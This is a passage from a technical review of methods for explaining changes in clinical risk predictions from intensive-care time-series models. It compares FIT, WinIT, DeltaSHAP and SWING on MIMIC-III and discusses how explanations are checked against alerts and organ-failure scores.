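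In a second test, the correct explanations were known because the model had to detect acute kidney injury, which the researchers defined by creatinine and urine output. A correct explanation had to select one of those two. Temporal integrated gradients did so in 55 of 100 cases, odds ratios in 53, plain gradients in 52 and random choice in 10. The differences among the top three methods are too small to rank them with only 100 cases.

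### FIT and WinIT

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT, one of the methods in the HiRID comparison. It scores a new measurement by how much of the latest shift in the prediction that measurement accounts for:

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The current prediction is $p_t$, the previous one is $p_{t-1}$, and $p_{t-1,S}$ is the prediction when, of the new measurements, only those in $S$ are known. A second network generates plausible values for the other new measurements from the patient's history. The first term measures the whole shift in the prediction, and the second measures the part that $S$ does not explain.

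Suppose new results raise a patient's risk from 10% to 40%, and the new lactate result alone would have raised it to 30%. The whole shift is 0.311 and the part lactate leaves unexplained is 0.023, so lactate's score is the difference, about 0.29. If the risk had instead fallen from 40% to 10%, and lactate alone would have lowered it to 15%, the score would be about 0.22. Both scores are positive, so a doctor cannot tell from them whether lactate raised or lowered the risk.

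FIT also handles offsetting changes badly. When the patient in the two-input model goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the risk stays at 0.4 and the first term is zero. If the generator repeats old values, the recovery in saturation alone would take the risk to 0.1 and the fall in pressure alone would take it to 0.9, so the two changes score −0.31 and −0.75. A measurement that the model ignores would score zero, so a ranked list would put it above both of the changes that affect the risk.

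FIT is good at finding when a change happens. In one simulation, a hidden state that switched back and forth determined which input mattered. Gradient methods kept highlighting the relevant input for as long as the state lasted, while FIT highlighted the switch. FIT's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.171, compared with 0.041 for Integrated Gradients, the next-best method.

However, FIT credits a measurement only for a shift in the prediction at the same time step. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated data in which the outcome changed two steps after a spike in one input. With this delay, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.002 for FIT and 0.996 for WinIT, the paper's own method. FIT scored 0.803 when the outcome changed immediately.

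WinIT calculates the importance of a feature at time $a$ for the prediction at a later time $b$ as

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b$$

where $i_a^b$ is the size of the change in the prediction when generated values replace the feature from $a$ through $b$. Suppose replacing lactate from hour 3 to hour 5 moves the hour-5 prediction by 0.30, and replacing it only in hours 4 and 5 moves it by 0.05. The hour-3 result then has an importance of 0.25. Hiding only the hour-3 result would understate its importance, because later results carry much of the same information.

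WinIT then averages these values over the predictions that follow, up to ten steps in the main experiments. At the bedside, the newest measurement has only one prediction to average over, so its score can't include effects on later predictions. WinIT also measures the size of each effect but not its direction. Its scores describe how much a measurement has influenced a series of predictions, which is related to, but not the same as, the difference between two predictions.

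### How DeltaSHAP divides a change

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, wanted explanations with a direction, fast enough for a monitor. They apply the Shapley calculation to the new measurements only. For a group $S$ of new measurements, the value to be shared out is

$$v(S) = f(H \cup S) - f(H)$$

where $H$ is the patient's history and $f(H)$ is the prediction without any of the new measurements. The method has four steps:

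1. Fill in the latest time step with the last recorded values and run the model. This gives $f(H)$.
2. Put the new measurements into the record one at a time, in random order, and note how far the prediction moves each time.
3. Repeat this with other random orders and average the movements for each measurement.
4. Rescale the averages so that they add up to the total change.

For the patient who goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), step 1 gives a risk of 0.4. Whichever new reading comes first, saturation adds nothing and blood pressure adds 0.5, so their attributions are 0 and 0.5. In any single order, the changes add up to the total change in risk, so step 4 makes no correction as long as the same orders are used for every measurement.

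The total is not quite the change in risk a doctor would see on the screen. Kim and colleagues describe it as the difference between consecutive predictions, but $f(H)$ is a new prediction for the current hour with old values filled in. Suppose the displayed risk was 30% an hour ago and is 40% now, but would be 34% without the new results because low blood pressure has lasted another hour. The attributions add up to six percentage points, while the displayed risk has risen by ten. In an hour without new measurements, DeltaSHAP attributes nothing, even if the displayed risk has changed.

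The researchers tested DeltaSHAP on a MIMIC-III model that predicts death within 24 hours. They removed the highest-ranked quarter of the latest measurements one by one and added up how far the prediction moved. DeltaSHAP scored 22.59 and the next best method 13.95, an improvement of 62%. FIT and Integrated Gradients did slightly better on another measure, the resulting drop in the model's AUC. The reported 33% saving in time compares 0.02 with 0.03, and because both figures are rounded, the true saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

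This test "removed" a measurement by replacing it with the last recorded value. DeltaSHAP uses the same replacement to calculate its attributions, so the test gave it an advantage.

### Turning the change into one function

*Delta-XAI* offers a more general solution, which lets almost any explanation method address a change. It defines a new function of the patient's record,

$$g(X) = f(\text{window ending at } T_2) - f(\text{window ending at } T_1)$$

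where $T_1$ is the earlier time and $T_2$ the later one. The output of $g$ is the change in the prediction. An explanation method that would normally explain $f$ can then explain $g$ as if it were any other model. Kim and colleagues adapted 14 existing methods in this way, four of which needed small modifications. The two windows must overlap.

Methods that explain a change in risk directly focus by default on the outcome whose probability has risen most. If a patient's sepsis risk drops from 90% to 50%, they explain the rise in the probability of "no sepsis" from 10% to 50%. A measurement that lowered the sepsis risk then gets a positive attribution, so a display has to show which outcome the signs refer to.

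Subtracting the two explanations gives the same answer as explaining $g$ only if the method is linear, meaning that its attributions for a difference between two functions equal the difference between their attributions. If the method is also complete, the attributions add up to the change in risk. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline is both linear and complete.

For methods that learn a mask, subtracting the explanations at two times does not explain the change in risk. If DynaMask gives lactate a value of 1 at both times because the prediction depends on it at both, the difference is 0, even if lactate's contribution has grown from five points to 30. On MIMIC-III, the differences between DynaMask's explanations had a correlation of −0.19 with the measured effects of removing measurements. Applying DynaMask to $g$ raised the correlation only to 0.04, although it did much better at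 finding measurements whose removal changed the prediction.

Even a valid subtraction can still attribute part of the change in risk to an input that didn't change. With (0, 0) as the fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients applied to $g$ assigns saturation 0.1 of the rise from (1, 0) to (1, 1), although saturation is the same at both points.

### New data, delayed effects and data leaving the window

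A monitor with a fixed window of, say, 48 hours drops its oldest data whenever it adds new data. For a linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, Kim and colleagues prove that the change in the prediction is exactly

$$\sum_{\text{new}} \phi(t \mid T_2) \;+\; \sum_{\text{shared}} \big[\phi(t \mid T_2) - \phi(t \mid T_1)\big] \;-\; \sum_{\text{dropped}} \phi(t \mid T_1)$$

Here $\phi(t \mid T)$ is the attribution given to the measurements from time $t$ when explaining the prediction at time $T$. The sums cover the times that appear only in the later window, in both windows, and only in the earlier window.

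As an invented example, take a three-hour window and a baseline risk of 10%. The attributions are in percentage points:

| Measurements from | Prediction at hour 3 | Prediction at hour 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 6 | Outside the window |
| Hour 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hour 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Hour 4 | Not yet measured | 5 |
| Predicted risk | 30% | 36% |

The risk rises by six points. The newest measurements add five points, and those from hours 2 and 3 add another seven because the model now gives more weight to something that happened in hour 3. Hour 1 is no longer included, which lowers the risk by six points. The largest contribution comes from the measurements in hours 2 and 3, which a doctor who looked only at the newest measurements would miss.

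Dropped data can also make a change in risk misleading. If hour 1 had left the window and nothing else had changed, the risk would have fallen by six points because the model no longer received an old abnormal result, even though the patient was no better. DeltaSHAP cannot show this effect because it attributes changes only to new measurements.

Getting the sum right requires matching measurements by clock time. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, which uses the method to monitor data centres, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) point out that subtracting one window's map from the next, cell by cell, would mix measurements from different times.

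*DynSurvX* (2026) divides Shapley values by time, giving one value to the whole history of a measurement and further values to intervals within it. The interval values show when the history mattered to one survival prediction, but a doctor would still need a decomposition like the one above to explain why that prediction had changed.

### SWING's path through past windows

Integrated Gradients usually starts from a baseline of zeros. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that this makes all the values in the record shrink or grow together along the path. The intermediate records may not resemble any real patient, and the model's gradients there may mean little.

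Kim and colleagues designed Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING) to avoid this. It uses the patient's own window from one step earlier as the baseline. If the path covers several hours, it passes through each window in between, so it stays close to the patient's actual records.

When each prediction has its own baseline, the difference between two explanations may not add up to the change in risk. Suppose the risk was 30% at hour 9, 40% at hour 10, 45% at hour 14 and 60% at hour 15, and a doctor wants to know why it rose between hours 10 and 15. The explanation for hour 15 uses hour 14 as its baseline and accounts for 15 percentage points. The explanation for hour 10 uses hour 9 and accounts for 10. The difference between them accounts for only 5 points of the 20-point rise.

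SWING therefore uses both baselines for both predictions:

$$\phi_{\text{SWING}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(\mathrm{IG}_{\,i \to T_2} - \mathrm{IG}_{\,i \to T_1}\Big)$$

The index $i$ ranges over the two baselines, in this case the windows ending at hours 9 and 14. With the hour 9 baseline, the two paths account for 30 and 10 points, a difference of 20. With the hour 14 baseline, they account for 15 and −5 points, also a difference of 20. The average of the two differences is therefore 20 points, the full rise in risk.

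For consecutive predictions, the earlier window is also the baseline for the later one, so one of the formula's four paths has zero length. Summing each feature's attributions over time cancels two of the other paths, leaving ordinary Integrated Gradients with the previous window as its baseline. In the two-input model, this attributes the whole 0.5 to blood pressure and none to saturation. Unlike DeltaSHAP, SWING compares whole windows, so its total includes delayed effects and the effect of data dropped from the window.

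### Results on MIMIC-III

The main test used a model that takes the last 48 hours of a patient's record and predicts death within the next 24 hours. Kim and colleagues explained changes in the predicted risk between consecutive hours, then removed measurements one at a time by replacing each with its previous value. They started with the 50 highest-ranked measurements and, separately, with the 50 lowest-ranked.

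They scored these removals with measures from *TIMING*, which add up the size of every change in the prediction. If removing one measurement raises the prediction by 0.2 and removing the next lowers it by 0.2, the total is 0.4. Removing both at once would show no change, even though both mattered. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could be designed to inflate this total by alternating between measurements with opposite effects.

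The "macro" version of each measure first averages a measurement's attributions over the explanations of nearby predictions, including later ones. The correlation in the last column compares the size of each attribution with how much the explained change in risk shifted when the researchers removed that measurement. All figures except the correlations are in thousandths.

| Method | Top 50 removed (higher is better) | Top 50, macro (higher is better) | Bottom 50 removed (lower is better) | Bottom 50, macro (lower is better) | Correlation |
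|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 22.27 | 17.76 | 18.20 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 24.87 | 29.22 | 26.11 | 0.21 |
| Augmented occlusion | 13.24 | 17.16 | 36.13 | 24.13 | 0.28 |
| Feature occlusion | 13.14 | 17.79 | 44.02 | 16.92 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 16.14 | 33.55 | 29.46 | 0.17 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 7.11 | 35.52 | 12.07 | 0.06 |

Feature occlusion replaces a measurement with random noise, while augmented occlusion replaces it with a value drawn from other records. SWING's attributions have the highest correlation with the measured effects, at 0.40, compared with 0.28 for augmented occlusion and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. But a correlation of 0.40 means the attributions account for only about 16% of the variation in those effects.

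WinIT beats SWING on the macro measure for the top 50, and the two are nearly equal on a related measure that gives more weight to the highest ranks (15.45 for WinIT and 15.52 for SWING). WinIT's strong results here are unsurprising because it already averages over later predictions. A doctor reading an alert doesn't have those later explanations, so the ordinary measure, on which SWING leads, is closer to clinical use. FIT and feature occlusion have the best macro scores for the bottom 50. FIT's score is weak evidence that it ranks measurements well, because removing its top 50 changed the prediction even less than removing its bottom 50.

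SWING did best when the risk changed a lot. Its correlation was 0.57 for changes of at least ten percentage points and 0.32 for smaller changes. Augmented occlusion had a correlation of 0.42 for the larger changes. SWING's result is encouraging because large changes are the most likely to set off an alert.

SWING's advantage shrank over longer gaps. When the two predictions were 24 hours apart, removing the 50 measurements SWING ranked highest moved the prediction by 41.07, compared with 45.75 for Integrated Gradients and 58.83 for TIMING. The correlations for SWING and TIMING were almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.22. SWING still did best when the researchers removed the 50 lowest-ranked measurements, scoring 60.29 against TIMING's 97.93, but it only matched augmented occlusion on the macro version of that test. A doctor therefore has less reason to prefer SWING when comparing this morning's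 risk with yesterday's than when comparing consecutive hours.

The researchers who designed SWING also designed most of these measures, and the rest come from *TIMING*, whose three authors all worked on *Delta-XAI* too. Independent tests would be stronger evidence. Rajkumar and colleagues compared SWING with four other methods on 50 cases of simulated temperature readings from a data centre, and report that the results do "not support Full-SWING superiority". However, their test was small and in another field, and they wrote their own version of SWING without establishing that it gives the same numbers as the original.

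They mainly wanted to save computation, so they calculated a new explanation only when the score departed from its recent average, the inputs drifted or the last explanation became too old. For the temperature model, this happened at about 8% of time steps. In between, the display kept the last explanation and labelled it as old. A hospital monitor could do the same, so that doctors would at least not mistake an old explanation for an account of the latest change.

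### What forward-filling counts as unchanged

On MIMIC-III, for all 14 methods other than SWING, removing the 50 lowest-ranked measurements changed the prediction more than removing the 50 highest-ranked. This is odd because even with random rankings, the two changes should be about equal. The pattern disappears on two simulated datasets, where every value is newly generated.

Forward-filling is the likely reason. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline may rank several copies of one high lactate result near the top, because high lactate contributes to the risk. Removing a copy then changes nothing because the replacement value is identical, which is also why DynaMask can miss a steady lactate. Removing a low-ranked cell that holds a new measurement, however, can change the prediction.

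SWING gives no attribution to a value that has stayed the same for several steps, so repeated values don't take up its top ranks. This is an advantage when explaining a change, because a constant lactate did not cause the score to move. But the test uses the same definition of "unchanged", so some of SWING's lead must come from that agreement.

Forward-filling is a good choice because it keeps patient records more realistic. When Kim and colleagues replaced removed measurements, an index of how unrealistic the records had become was 0.840 with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with forward-filling. The same attributions also scored more than twice as high with zeros, so a large part of the apparent effect came from feeding the model implausible records.

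More than one record can be plausible, though, and the explanation depends on which one is used for comparison. Suppose a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has gone from 1.2 to 1.4 to 1.6 and the new result is 1.8. Forward-filling compares the new result with 1.6 and so attributes the rise in risk to it. A generator like the ones in FIT and WinIT may have learned the trend and predict a value near 1.8, so the new result would get almost none of the attribution. A doctor who wants to know what has changed since the last test needs forward-filling, while one who wants to know what was unexpected needs the generator.

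For survival models, *DynSHAP* (2026) fills hidden values with predictions based on the rest of the record. These predictions can preserve the links between measurements, but the second model that generates them may be wrong about an unusual patient. DeltaSHAP avoids such models partly because of this risk and partly because they are slow.

The choice affects tests of explanations as well as the explanations themselves. Leung and colleagues used several rules to remove important measurements from MIMIC-III records. One rule replaced the measurement and every later value of the same feature with the value before it. Another stopped replacing values once the feature had changed by more than one standard deviation. WinIT ranked first each time, but the order of gradient and occlusion methods depended on the rule, because the first rule penalises methods that highlight recent measurements.

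Forward-filling can also hide good news. If a second lactate result is normal and unchanged from the first, DeltaSHAP and SWING attribute none of the change in risk to it. That is correct for a model that receives only the filled values, because it can't distinguish a new result from a copy of the old one. But a doctor might find the new result the most reassuring item in the chart.

### Why an explained rise is not a cause

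Attributions that add up to the change in risk explain the change in the model's score, not what happened in the patient's body. Hardt and colleagues give the example of noradrenaline, which doctors give to patients in shock. The drug lowers their risk of dying, but a model can learn to associate it with death because the patients who receive it are so ill. If the predicted risk jumps when the drug is started, an explanation that attributes the jump to the drug is faithful to the model, but a doctor who stopped the drug because of that explanation could kill the patient. The researchers therefore limited their explanations to laboratory results and vital signs.

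That restriction does not remove the problem. In their data, a tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml was associated with a high risk of death, even though 500 ml is normal. The association persisted among patients on ventilators. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver either a target volume, commonly 500 ml, or a target pressure, and they choose the volume setting more often for serious cases. Switching a patient to the volume setting could therefore raise the predicted risk, and a correct attribution would assign the increase to a normal tidal volume.

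## Checking explanations against recorded events and clinical knowledge

An explanation of a prediction for a deteriorating patient makes sense to a doctor only if the model responds to the deterioration, the explanation reflects the model, and the result fits what clinicians know. Failures of these three conditions can look the same to the doctor. For example, a doctor who saw a rise in risk attributed to a normal tidal volume would probably think the explanation was wrong, although the fault is in what the model learned.

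Suppose a hospital's model predicts a risk of $0.1 + 0.3a$, where $a$ is 1 when oxygen saturation is low and 0 otherwise. The model does not use blood pressure. If a patient with low saturation then develops low blood pressure, the predicted risk stays at 0.4, and a faithful explanation still attributes 0.3 to saturation and nothing to blood pressure. This explanation correctly shows that the model did not respond to the fall in pressure, although a doctor would call it wrong. A display that highlighted every abnormal vital sign would satisfy the doctor but hide the model's failure to use blood pressure.

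### Models that do not respond to deterioration

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's predicted risk rises when a patient's vital signs become dangerous. They call this responsiveness, a term that here describes the prediction, not the explanation. Their main tests used models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The models were trained on MIMIC-III records, in which 13.2% of the patients died, and raised an alert at a predicted risk of 22%.

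The researchers replaced one or more vital signs with abnormal values in real records of survivors with healthy readings. When a single vital sign was in a dangerous range, logistic regression and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, each detected about 38% of the cases. A larger LSTM that first processes each vital sign separately detected 22%. Its output did not change in response to very slow breathing and hardly changed in response to abnormal glucose. It also predicted a 1% risk for a patient with no motor response and a 58% risk for one with a better motor response but the same eye and verbal scores.

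The recognition rates depend on how the researchers labelled the cases. They labelled a record as a death if its readings stayed in a critical range, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. A patient whose only problem is a high temperature will often survive, so a predicted risk below 22% is not always a mistake. The change in risk is better evidence, because the risk should at least rise when six vital signs become critically high together. It fell in every such case with logistic regression, but rose in two-thirds of them with the LSTM and in more than 90% with the larger network.

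A faithful explanation of the logistic regression's predictions would look absurd to a clinician. With the healthy record as the baseline, completeness requires the attributions of the six abnormal readings to add up to a negative number, which would mean that six dangerous readings together lowered the patient's predicted risk. The clinician would have good reason to distrust the model, but not the explainer.

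Pias and colleagues also created 12 records in which vital signs worsened over the 48 hours, and two doctors confirmed that all 12 patients should get a high predicted risk. The LSTM detected eight of them, while logistic regression and the larger network detected four each. The LSTM had an advantage because the researchers made these records by following its gradients towards a higher predicted risk. Even so, its predicted risks for the patients it detected averaged only 22–23%, barely enough for an alert.

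All these tests used altered records, and some combinations may never occur in a real patient. The researchers accept that the altered records differ much more from the training data than ordinary test records do, which accounts for some of the failures. They still consider them unacceptable because a hospital could receive patients in such conditions. Giving more weight to deaths during training did not solve the problem. A transformer responded better but still missed very slow breathing and high temperatures.

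In their results, glucose ranked high in feature importance, yet the LSTM's predicted risk hardly changed when glucose became critically high or low. A clinician who saw glucose near the top of a list of important features could reasonably but wrongly assume that the model would react to a glucose emergency.

Stable explanations are easier to guarantee when the model is smooth, but Pias and colleagues warn that optimising a clinical model for smoothness could make it even less sensitive to changes in the patient. A developer who smooths a model to steady its explanations should therefore repeat tests like these afterwards.

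### Comparing the top reason with the next alert

If a model does respond, researchers can compare its explanations with what happened next. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (XAI means explainable AI), using data from Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane. Their models used vital signs, summaries such as each sign's minimum and slope, and background items such as age and length of stay to predict whether an adult on an ordinary ward would trigger a "red flag" alert within the next eight hours. They also studied models that predict whether a child will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

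For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a neural network. They explained XGBoost with SHAP, and the neural network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. Deep Taylor Decomposition works backwards through the network and divides each neuron's output among its inputs. Its values are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

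The hospital's system records which vital sign sets off each red flag, and the researchers used this record as the correct answer. For each alert that a model predicted correctly, they checked whether the top feature in the explanation came from the vital sign that later triggered the alert. For example, minimum oxygen saturation counted as a match for an oxygen alert. If several red flags occurred within the eight hours, only the first counted. The readmission data contained no equivalent record, so this test covered only deterioration.

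| Model and explainer | Top feature matched the alert | Administrative feature ranked first | Match rate without those cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network with SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network with Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

Length of stay was the main administrative feature, and it can never match an alert because no alert depends on it. The last column divides each match rate by the share of cases in which no administrative feature ranked first. These adjusted rates agree with the 75–80% that Brankovic and colleagues report, so nearly all of the gap between 48% and 73% comes from how often length of stay ranked first. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of explainer. With SHAP, changing from XGBoost to the neural network raised the match rate by 21 percentage points, while changing the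 explainer on the neural network raised it by four.

A high ranking for length of stay may have been correct. If XGBoost had learned that long-stay patients deteriorate more often, a faithful explanation should have put length of stay first, even though that is of little use to a doctor. Excluding those cases shows how good the explanations are when they name a vital sign, but a doctor using the XGBoost model would still have seen an administrative reason for more than a third of the correct alerts.

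Brankovic and colleagues describe the triggers as the true causes, but a trigger is only the first reading to cross a threshold. In a patient with pneumonia, breathing might speed up hours before oxygen saturation falls low enough for an alert. An explanation that named the breathing rate would describe both the model and the illness well, yet it would count as a mismatch with the trigger.

The match rates are also hard to judge because the researchers did not compare them with a constant explanation, one that names the same variable for every patient. If, hypothetically, 45% of the hospital's alerts were for low oxygen saturation, a display that always named oxygen saturation would match 45% of the time, close to the rate for XGBoost with SHAP.

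### Agreement between methods and over five runs

Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether different combinations of model and explainer gave the same reasons for the same patient. On the deterioration data, they report that the combinations agreed on the top feature in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in under 3%, in any order. On the readmission data, the combinations agreed on the top feature in 55% of cases and on the top two in under 1%. A doctor given three reasons for an alert would therefore almost never have got the same three from every combination.

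The 84% agreement does not fit the other results. XGBoost with SHAP ranked an administrative feature first in 37% of cases, while Deep Taylor Decomposition did so in 2.7%. If both figures describe the same patients, the two combinations must have disagreed in at least 34% of cases, so agreement among all combinations could not exceed 66%. Agreement also falls to 82% when features derived from the same vital sign count as equal, although this looser rule cannot lower it. The researchers may have used different sets of cases for these calculations, or included agreement between runs of the same method in the average.

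The low agreement on longer lists is less alarming because two lists that name different inputs may still lead a doctor to the same diagnosis. Breathing rate, oxygen flow and oxygen saturation, for example, can all indicate the same lung problem. A companion paper by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, identifies three clinical sources of disagreement: such links between inputs, missing information and errors in the record.

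The two papers also show that the same explanation method can produce different but plausible feature rankings for much the same prediction task. Both applied Deep Taylor Decomposition to a neural network trained on the same hospital's deterioration data. In the companion paper, the network had convolutional layers, and level of consciousness was the most important feature overall. In the later paper, the network had dense layers, and level of consciousness was not among the top five features. Clinicians would accept either ranking, so their approval could not show which one was faithful to its network.

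To measure consistency, the researchers trained each model five times and compared the average explanation over all patients. SHAP's averages changed little between runs. Deep Taylor Decomposition's changed the most, although it had the highest raw match rate with the alerts. An average over all patients can stay the same even when individual explanations change, because one patient's change can offset another's.

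For individual patients, the researchers compared the direction of SHAP's attributions across XGBoost, the neural network and the five runs. For deterioration, the direction agreed in 99% of cases for the top feature, 86% for the top five and 58% for all features. For readmission, the figures were 97%, 75% and 41%. A doctor can therefore be fairly confident about whether the top feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, but not about the direction of features far down the list.

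The consistency criterion from Toronto requires explanations to change with the prediction and not to depend on the model's design. Brankovic and colleagues state both requirements but measure only the second. They say the first "suggests causality" and point out that SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition find patterns, not causes. But checking whether an explanation changed with a prediction doesn't require knowing what caused the patient's illness. The researchers could have compared the software's predictions and explanations at two times in the same patient.

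The alert records could support an even better test. Some patients probably had an alert for low blood pressure on one day and an alert for low oxygen saturation on another. Researchers could check whether the explanation before each alert named the right vital sign, and count a patient as a success only if both explanations did. An explanation that never changed would fail for every such patient, because it could match only one of the two alerts.

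### Organ-failure scores as a yardstick

Few hospitals record what triggered every alert, so Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used an established severity score in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). For instance, a creatinine level above 1.2 mg/dl scores at least 1 for the kidneys. The researchers gave each measurement its organ system's score at that time, then tested whether explanations gave more weight to measurements with a score above zero. They measured this with an AUC, which shows how well the attributions separated abnormal measurements from normal ones.

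The paper introduces a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern covers a small set of clinical variables and certain time periods, and another component selects the patterns that drive a prediction. The researchers compared this method with existing ones on five prediction models, three tasks and two databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

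No method matched the organ scores closely. Averaged over tasks and databases, the highest AUC for any method on any model was 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. More surprisingly, one method could score higher than another on faithfulness but lower on plausibility, as in the results for STraTS, a transformer for irregularly timed clinical measurements. Faithfulness is the average change in the prediction when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked measurements.

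| Method | Faithfulness | Match with organ scores (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| DynaMask | 0.252 | 0.50 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.100 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.58 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.067 | 0.54 |
| WinIT | 0.044 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.009 | 0.50 |

DynaMask found the measurements that most affected the model's predictions, but its explanations matched the organ scores no better than chance. WinIT's explanations matched the scores best, so a hospital that chose the method that looked most clinically sensible would have picked it, even though it was the least faithful method in the table apart from random attributions.

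DynaMask's lead depends partly on how the researchers removed measurements. When they replaced each one with its median value instead of deleting it, DynaMask scored 0.076 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.106. When they used the patient's nearest other value, DynaMask's score in the paper's summary is only 0.034. But DynaMask's six detailed results average about 0.09, which would put it first again, so the summary figure is probably a mistake.

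A faithful explanation can score badly on this test. About 86% of the patients survived, and a model may predict survival because a patient's readings are normal. An explanation that highlights a normal lactate as evidence of safety is then correct, but it scores badly because the lactate has an organ score of zero. Colouring each measurement by its SOFA score would get a perfect 1.0 without using the model.

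Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds miss trends and interactions between organs, and they call the measure "necessary but not sufficient" for clinical plausibility. Passing the test is not necessary for faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a poor model should fail it. Scores also vary widely between tasks, which is not visible in the averages. On one of the five models, the sparse autoencoder scored 0.756 when the task was predicting death in MIMIC-III, but 0.312, well below chance, when it was predicting a long stay in MIMIC-IV.

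Making explanations more plausible can also make them less faithful. The sparse autoencoder has a penalty that encourages each pattern to use variables from a single organ system. When the researchers switched off this penalty in one model, faithfulness rose from 0.149 to 0.184, while the match with organ scores fell from 0.756 to 0.734. The share of patterns with at least two variables from the same organ system also fell, from 91.9% to 36.9%. The model had apparently combined information across organs in ways that clinical categories do not capture. This was a single experiment on one task, but developers will probably face the same choice elsewhere.

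### When the signs are the wrong way round

A mismatch is easiest to notice when an explanation gets the direction wrong. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, describe two intensive-care patients whose explanations had this error. They trained a language model to write out the evidence for survival and for death before estimating the risk. For comparison, they applied Integrated Gradients to STraTS, and two clinicians reviewed the interpretations.

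One patient, who survived, had a coma score of 15, which means full consciousness, and a bicarbonate of 19 mEq/l, which is low and can indicate too much acid in the blood. A clinician would consider the coma score reassuring and the bicarbonate worrying, and the language model labelled them the same way. Integrated Gradients gave both the opposite sign. For the other patient, who died, it marked a very high white cell count and a high blood urea as favourable.

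The fault in these cases could lie with the model or the explainer. STraTS might have learned the wrong relationship, perhaps because doctors measure bicarbonate more often in certain patients. Or Integrated Gradients might have misrepresented a relationship that STraTS had learned correctly. The language model's more sensible reasons can't show which happened, because they describe a different model. Overall accuracy can't either, because STraTS and the language model ranked patients equally well on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.873 each.

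The choice of baseline could explain some of the reversals. If the baseline for bicarbonate were zero, a value of 19 would count as high, and a model that treats high bicarbonate as safe would correctly give it a favourable attribution. A zero baseline cannot explain the reversal for the coma score, because 15 would also count as high, and a high coma score is favourable. All four of the attribution signs that Jang and colleagues criticise are reversed, so a mix-up over which outcome a positive attribution supports is also worth ruling out.

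Rerunning STraTS once with the bicarbonate raised from 19 to a normal 24, and the rest of the record unchanged, would help to separate these possibilities. If the predicted risk fell, the low value had been raising it and the explanation was misleading. If the risk rose, the explanation was correct and the model's behavior was strange. The same check would work for any attribution that surprises a clinician.

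### What a match or mismatch can show

The two possible faults, one in the model and one in the explanation, combine in four ways:

| | The explanation reflects the model | The explanation does not reflect the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses sensible evidence** | It looks plausible, and it is right | It may look wrong and discredit a sound model |
| **The model uses poor evidence** | It looks wrong, which is a useful warning | It may look plausible and hide the fault |

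Clinicians usually see only whether the explanation looks plausible. If it does, they can rule out only the lower left cell, and if it doesn't, only the upper left.

Clinicians are still worth asking because their knowledge is independent of the training data, so they can recognise a model that has learned to treat noradrenaline or a normal tidal volume as a danger. A test that only compares the explanation with the model cannot detect this error, because the explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. Clinicians also have to act on the explanation, and an accurate one that makes no sense to them is of little use at the bedside.

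The case against plausibility is strongest when developers use it to choose between explainers. If they keep only the explanations that clinicians like, they will tend to discard the ones that reveal faults in the model. They could also discard a real discovery, since a model can find a pattern that no doctor has noticed. Experts can also approve of reasons that have nothing to do with the model, as they often did with the odds ratios in the study by Hardt and colleagues.

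Checking whether an explanation is clinically plausible is a good way to find problems but a poor way to rule them out. The check is more informative once other tests have narrowed the possibilities. If rerunning the model shows that it responds to a fall in blood pressure, and the explanation accurately reflects that response, then a mismatch with clinical opinion means that the model's assessment of the patient differs from the clinicians', which is worth having a doctor review.

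The same problem affects the consistency criterion from Toronto, which requires explanations to change only for clinically relevant reasons. Suppose a nurse who is worried about a patient starts measuring their vital signs every 15 minutes. The number of recorded vital signs was among the top features in the Brisbane deterioration models, so the predicted risk might rise even if the readings had not changed. A faithful explanation would have to attribute the rise to the extra measurements. It is debatable whether the nurse's worry is clinically relevant, but no change to the explainer could remove its effect on the prediction. Explanations can meet the criterion only if the model's predictions change for clinically relevant reasons.

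Brankovic and colleagues set three demanding conditions for using explanations to choose a treatment. Sufficiently different explanation methods must agree on which inputs matter, changing those inputs must change the model's output, and the changed output must match real results. Their study tested only the first condition. Pias and colleagues tested something close to the second, and several of the models in that study would have failed it.

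### What a clinician-informed checklist asks

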